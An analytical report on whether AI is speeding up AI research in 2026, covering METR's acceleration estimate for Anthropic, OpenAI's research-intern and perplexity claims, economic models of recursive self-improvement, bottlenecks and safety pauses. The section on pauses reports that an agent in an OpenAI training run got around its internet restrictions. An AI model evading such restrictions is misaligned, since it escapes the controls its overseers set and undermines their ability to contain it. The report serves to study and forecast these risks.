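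The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%. Opus 4.5 was the best model of November 2025. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. All models were tested on the same cases, so comparing the models is more informative than either score alone.

The 64% score doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments at which it already knew the researcher's choice could be improved. Any sensible alternative therefore had a good chance of winning, yet in about a third of cases the judge did not prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion to a step that had gone wrong.

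Anthropic then ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that it was not simply favouring Claude's answers. It also allows a rough estimate of what would happen if a researcher always followed the model. If a share w of the researcher's own choices is weak, the model's suggestion would be the better one in

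0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of all cases. This exceeds one half only if w is above 68%, and few researchers can be wrong that often. A model with these scores would be more useful as a source of second opinions when a session is going badly than as a replacement for the person in charge. Anthropic presents the result as an early signal.

OpenAI made a broader claim in September 2026, when it announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition people still choose the research priorities, so the claim concerns execution, like Anthropic's AL4, and not the judgement that Anthropic's test is meant to measure.

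OpenAI's own data indicate how much direction the intern needs. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If such a task typically takes six hours, a three-day task (24 working hours) is equivalent to four of them. If interventions in each stretch are also independent, fewer than one in 16 three-day tasks (0.5⁴) would finish without intervention. Some interventions may have been changes of mind rather than corrections, but the estimate also leaves out failed tasks, many of which probably took up people's time too.

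### The pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the most detailed outside estimate of pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

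METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks in one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before.

The result was 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. METR judges overall that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

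The same assessment cites informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic staff who used its most capable unreleased model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. Someone who prepares 12 times as many experiments, for example, may not make progress 12 times as fast, because the experiments may have to wait for chips.

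The 1.9× figure depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and at 1.1 Anthropic would barely have sped up. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4×. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may improve faster than on the rest of research. If progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

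The estimate relies partly on models outsiders can't test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7×, the figure in the company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9×. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably have concluded that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. That conclusion is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

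METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At twice the old pace, 80% of the increase is 0.8×, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8×. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but do not explain why it lasted.

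Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Even with access to the evidence, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

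In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of pace that is simpler and easier to publish. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well a model predicts held-out text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. If the model gives the n actual tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and lower is better. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%.

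Perplexity doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, lists OpenAI's data points, which show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the two are almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning models. Developers also split text into tokens differently and use different test data, so their perplexity values are hard to compare. Like any measure of pace, perplexity can't separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power.

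### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of research, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI's work on R&D rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. AI need not account for the whole increase. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion is reasonable on METR's central estimates, though a true value of 1.5× would also fit the data.

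Anthropic's own answer changed within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained doubling due to AI |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Amended stock-market prospectus | Threshold met |

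The August statement, also reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), was firmer than the analysis behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of the risk report had a central estimate just below 2×. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2×. METR calculated 1.97× from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

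Thezvi gives Anthropic's estimate for the Opus 5.5 card as at least 1.5×. That was already more than some close observers had expected, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15× to 1.3× for the year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains why the two November documents are compatible. The system card assesses one released model, while the prospectus relies on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models. The determination is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic did not base it on its observations of current models.

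Anthropic has mixed incentives, because fast progress may impress investors but crossing the threshold brings obligations. Rodriguez reports that by the time it crosses the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace, which could show how much of the determination rests on measurements and how much on expected models.

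## Models of how faster engineering changes the pace of research

Agents that write training code can speed up AI research in two ways. Faster training and serving programs let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, and faster coding lets each researcher get more engineering done. Researchers use economic models to estimate how both effects change the pace of progress, and whether each generation of AI systems could speed up the research behind the next one enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Different assumptions lead to similar results when the gains are modest, but to very different results if agents make engineering ten or a hundred times faster while the supply of chips stays the same.

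### What a faster program is worth in time

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A laboratory that makes its training code s times as fast gains as much as if it had waited for its compute to grow by a factor of s. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

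time gained in years = ln s / ln g.

| Speedup of the whole job | Time gained at 5× a year | Time gained at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less training time, as Google reports for Gemini | 2.3 days | 2.6 days |
| 1.08×, as NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek-V3 | 17 days | 20 days |
| 1.33×, GPT-6 Astra's median in RSIBench-Infra | 2.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 2×, the most that code at half its hardware limit can gain | 5.2 months | 6 months |

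A given speedup equals more months of compute growth when compute grows slowly, so AI-written kernels would matter more in a chip shortage. If compute only doubled every year, a 1.33× speedup would equal almost five months of growth.

A one-off speedup raises the level of progress but not its rate. A laboratory that gains two months this year will still be only two months ahead next year unless it finds another speedup. If agents found a new 1.33× speedup every year, a laboratory's usable compute would grow 6.65-fold a year instead of fivefold. That is 18% faster on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate here because benchmark scores have risen roughly with the logarithm of compute.

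The four training systems in RSIBench-Infra started at 36 to 68% of their estimated hardware limits, so yearly gains of 1.33× would reach those limits in roughly one to four years. New chips and model designs create room for more gains, but engineers have always had to tune code for new chips, and the historical growth of compute already includes the gains from that tuning. Agents therefore speed up progress only if they find such gains faster than people did.

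Training methods have much more room for improvement than kernels. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. A better kernel can at most double the speed of code that already runs at half its limit.

Most research compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its R&D compute on final training runs in 2024. A general improvement to training code therefore mainly allows more experiments, but a kernel tuned for one model's dimensions may not help, since researchers often change those dimensions from one experiment to the next.

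Agents also use some of the chips that experiments need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI use rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, 250 working days of use would cost $150,000. Faster serving code lowers this cost and leaves more chips for experiments.

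### What faster coding is worth

An eightfold gain in coding speed can raise research output by only a third. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the researcher then works 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78 times as fast. But research output also depends on experiments. If 1% more labour raises output by only 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.78^0.5 = 1.33. All these values are illustrative.

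Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose assumptions some of his colleagues dispute, considers what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies. If coding is half of researchers' work and every project needs the other half in a fixed proportion to code, total code output can at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means either that much of the extra code adds little or that code can replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher might test five designs instead of spending a day deciding which one to try. If researchers still spent half their time coding and the two kinds of work contributed equally, their research output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. The number of lines alone doesn't show whether the true figure is closer to 1.78 or 2.83.

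The same question arises at the level of the laboratory, where extra labour may or may not make up for a shortage of chips. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [a·E^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

R is research output, E is compute for experiments, L is labour (including what agents add) and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = E^a × L^(1−a), the version used in the example above. Below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits output. With compute fixed and equal weights, research output would change as follows:

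| Elasticity of substitution | Labour 1.78× | Labour 4× | Labour 10× | Labour 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36× | 2.25× | 4.33× | 30× |
| 1 | 1.33× | 2.00× | 3.16× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.28× | 1.60× | 1.82× | 1.98× |
| 0.25 | 1.19× | 1.25× | 1.26× | 1.26× |

The four assumptions give nearly the same answer at 1.78×, but at 100× the highest result is 24 times the lowest. Experience with modest gains therefore provides little evidence about which assumption is right.

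Anthropic staff estimated that AI quadrupled their output. At σ = 1, that would double the pace of research, which matches METR's finding. The match may be a coincidence, because the weights are illustrative and the staff probably overestimated. In the bottom row, with σ = 0.25 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could raise the pace by more than 26%, but METR's best guess implies that AI alone raised it by about 80%. A very strict compute bottleneck therefore looks unlikely so far, unless experimental compute also started growing faster.

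Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories estimate it by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When better models speed up the next ones

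Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. As efficiency rises, further improvements may become harder to find.

In this model, if ideas get harder to find, a permanent increase in research effort speeds up progress only for a while. With the model's main values, 1.33 times as much effort eventually makes efficiency 1.33 times as high as it would have been, a lead of about three months if efficiency normally triples each year. In that case, faster coding and faster kernels raise efficiency but don't permanently speed up its growth, unless the uplift keeps growing from one AI model to the next.

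The uplift could keep growing through a feedback loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In simplified notation, their condition is

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort. The term e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of index points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by one.

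They calculate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relation between models' compute and their scores, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They find almost no direct evidence on e, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

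They then compare this with the gain since coding agents appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the first version of Claude Code, when it was still unclear whether agents benefited engineers. If uplift has since reached 4×, each point raised it by 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9%. That is below 15%, even though they think the 4× figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

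A loop below the threshold still adds to progress. At 9% per point its strength is about 0.56, so each gain leads to another 56% as large, and so on. These gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original. The two months from a 1.33× training speedup would eventually become almost five. If labour's uplift counts only half towards research effort, as in the coding example, the loop's strength is about 0.28 and the two months become three.

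The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate for pretraining, but they also list higher estimates that cover every stage of training. If research effort still triples each year, those estimates change the threshold as follows:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|
| 3× a year | 15% |
| 3.5× a year | 13% |
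| 10× a year | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% gain would be enough. If labour's uplift counts only half, the gain drops to about 4% and would again fall short. In METR (2026), a note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. Informal polls among Anthropic staff suggest that their uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest unreleased model. A true doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. The polls are weak evidence, but such a rise would be important because the gain from each new model matters more for the loop than the total gain so far.

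In this model, kernel improvements could cause a temporary burst of progress. By Amdahl's law, if two parts of training cost the same and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.82-fold. Further gains in that part could never more than double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as speeding up inference, and less with new model architectures, which take expensive experiments to evaluate.

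In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. An agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's results come from a single run, and newer or better-organised agents might get further. Still, the results suggest that spending more on the same agents brings diminishing returns.

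### Whether fixed compute would stop the acceleration

Anthropic argues that gains can compound even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well. It describes most progress as incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work, so each person can direct far more of it. Anthropic adds that improvement has not yet slowed in any capability it measures.

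This argument explains why research gets faster, but not why it would keep accelerating. Anthropic also says that large-scale research depends mainly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run at once. Those resources include chips, and faster coding does not directly produce more of them. Anthropic names chip production and electricity grids as possible limits, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

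Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research that the number of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits". If AI could match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Whether this would greatly speed up research depends largely on σ. In the table above, 100 times as much labour multiplies research output by 10 at σ = 1 but by less than 2 at σ = 0.5.

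The compute needed for each experiment could fall. With many more capable researchers, a lab could design smaller tests, stop failing runs earlier and learn more from each result, and so do more research with the same chips.

Evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite from another group makes this harder to assume. In that group's estimates, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If many improvements work only in large runs, agents can't fully test or use them without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which

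capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows.

They also reply that the expectation of ever more compute may have led laboratories to find algorithms that suit large runs. Researchers with a fixed supply might look for, and find, methods that suit small runs. Past data can't settle this, because no frontier laboratory has had to work that way for long.

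In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI recently improved very quickly. He argues that both reward enormous persistence in finding results that people have overlooked. The comparison fits kernels well, since a computer can check each attempt in seconds or minutes. It fits new training methods less well, because a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one that takes weeks.

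The same article describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that data may be another limit. Agents could help by writing more reinforcement-learning environments, but Anthropic's faulty environments in spring 2026 show that checking them can fall behind.

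METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Thezvi, who expects fast acceleration, notes that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

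Some critics attribute more of the acceleration to growth in compute. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Compute for experiments and agents could have grown faster while training compute stayed on trend, and extra labour may have been useful only because that additional compute was available.

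### Naam's reading of the laboratories' data

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' values imply a factor of only about 1.8 if the 4× uplift is taken at face value. In their model, Naam's range would correspond to an uplift of about 1.3× to 1.6× over those 16 points. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, so an uplift near 1.6× is plausible, but it is well below what Anthropic's staff report.

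Much of Naam's case rests on OpenAI's records of its agents' research tasks from January to July 2026. Even on tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and it was no higher in July than over the whole period.

| Measure or forecast | Task length at 80% success |
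|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research tasks | about 15 minutes |
| METR's coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| Naam's extrapolation for GPT-5.6 Sol | about 4 hours |
| Naam's extrapolation for GPT-6 Astra | about 11 hours |

Naam bases the two extrapolations on Epoch AI's rule of thumb that task length roughly doubles with every five additional index points. He acknowledges that the research tasks differ from METR's coding tasks, but thinks the gap is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

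The gap is good evidence that benchmark results overstate how long agents can work alone in a real laboratory, but it does not directly measure the feedback loop. Some interventions may reflect a change of plan rather than a failure. People also tend to give better agents harder tasks, which could hide an improvement even among tasks of similar length. The records end in July, just before OpenAI researchers' spending on AI rose sharply. Willison guesses that spending rose when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra.

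Agents can also speed up research without working alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work, yet METR still estimated a doubling of the pace. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against fully automated laboratories arriving soon than against a large speedup for human researchers. He also saw no sign of faster progress when he wrote in September. METR's November report has weakened that claim, but his argument from diminishing returns does not depend on it. Naam expects very rapid progress, and superhuman ability in fields where computers can check the answers.

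### Training time, testing and pauses

Even a strong feedback loop takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time for one round of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential otherwise.

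Suppose a new model takes two months of research, three months of training and one month of testing. If agents make the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 6 months to 4.2, a speedup of 1.43×. Making training 1.33× as fast would shorten the cycle to about 3.5 months. Training and testing would then take up nearly all the time, and a company can't shorten the testing much without learning less about the model.

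OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that safety decisions can set the pace of research regardless of engineering speed. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Compute that grows fivefold a year grows 6% in two weeks, so if the pause had delayed everything by that long, it would have cancelled a 6% training speedup. The actual loss was probably smaller, because other work continued.

In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said training would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause affected both routes to faster research, because a model without tools can't edit files or run experiments, and code that shortens training runs saves no time while training is paused.

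If all progress stops during a pause, then

average pace over a year = pace while working × share of the year worked.

A laboratory that works at twice its old pace but stops for three months of the year makes 1.5 times its old yearly progress. If it stops for six months, it makes no more progress than before. In practice, a pause reduces progress less when researchers can use the time to plan, analyse old results or build the missing safeguards.

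Faster research also means that a laboratory gives up more progress for each week it pauses, while a competitor that keeps working gains more. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The company had already called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. With such a mechanism, a laboratory that stopped to repair its safeguards could check that its competitors had stopped too.
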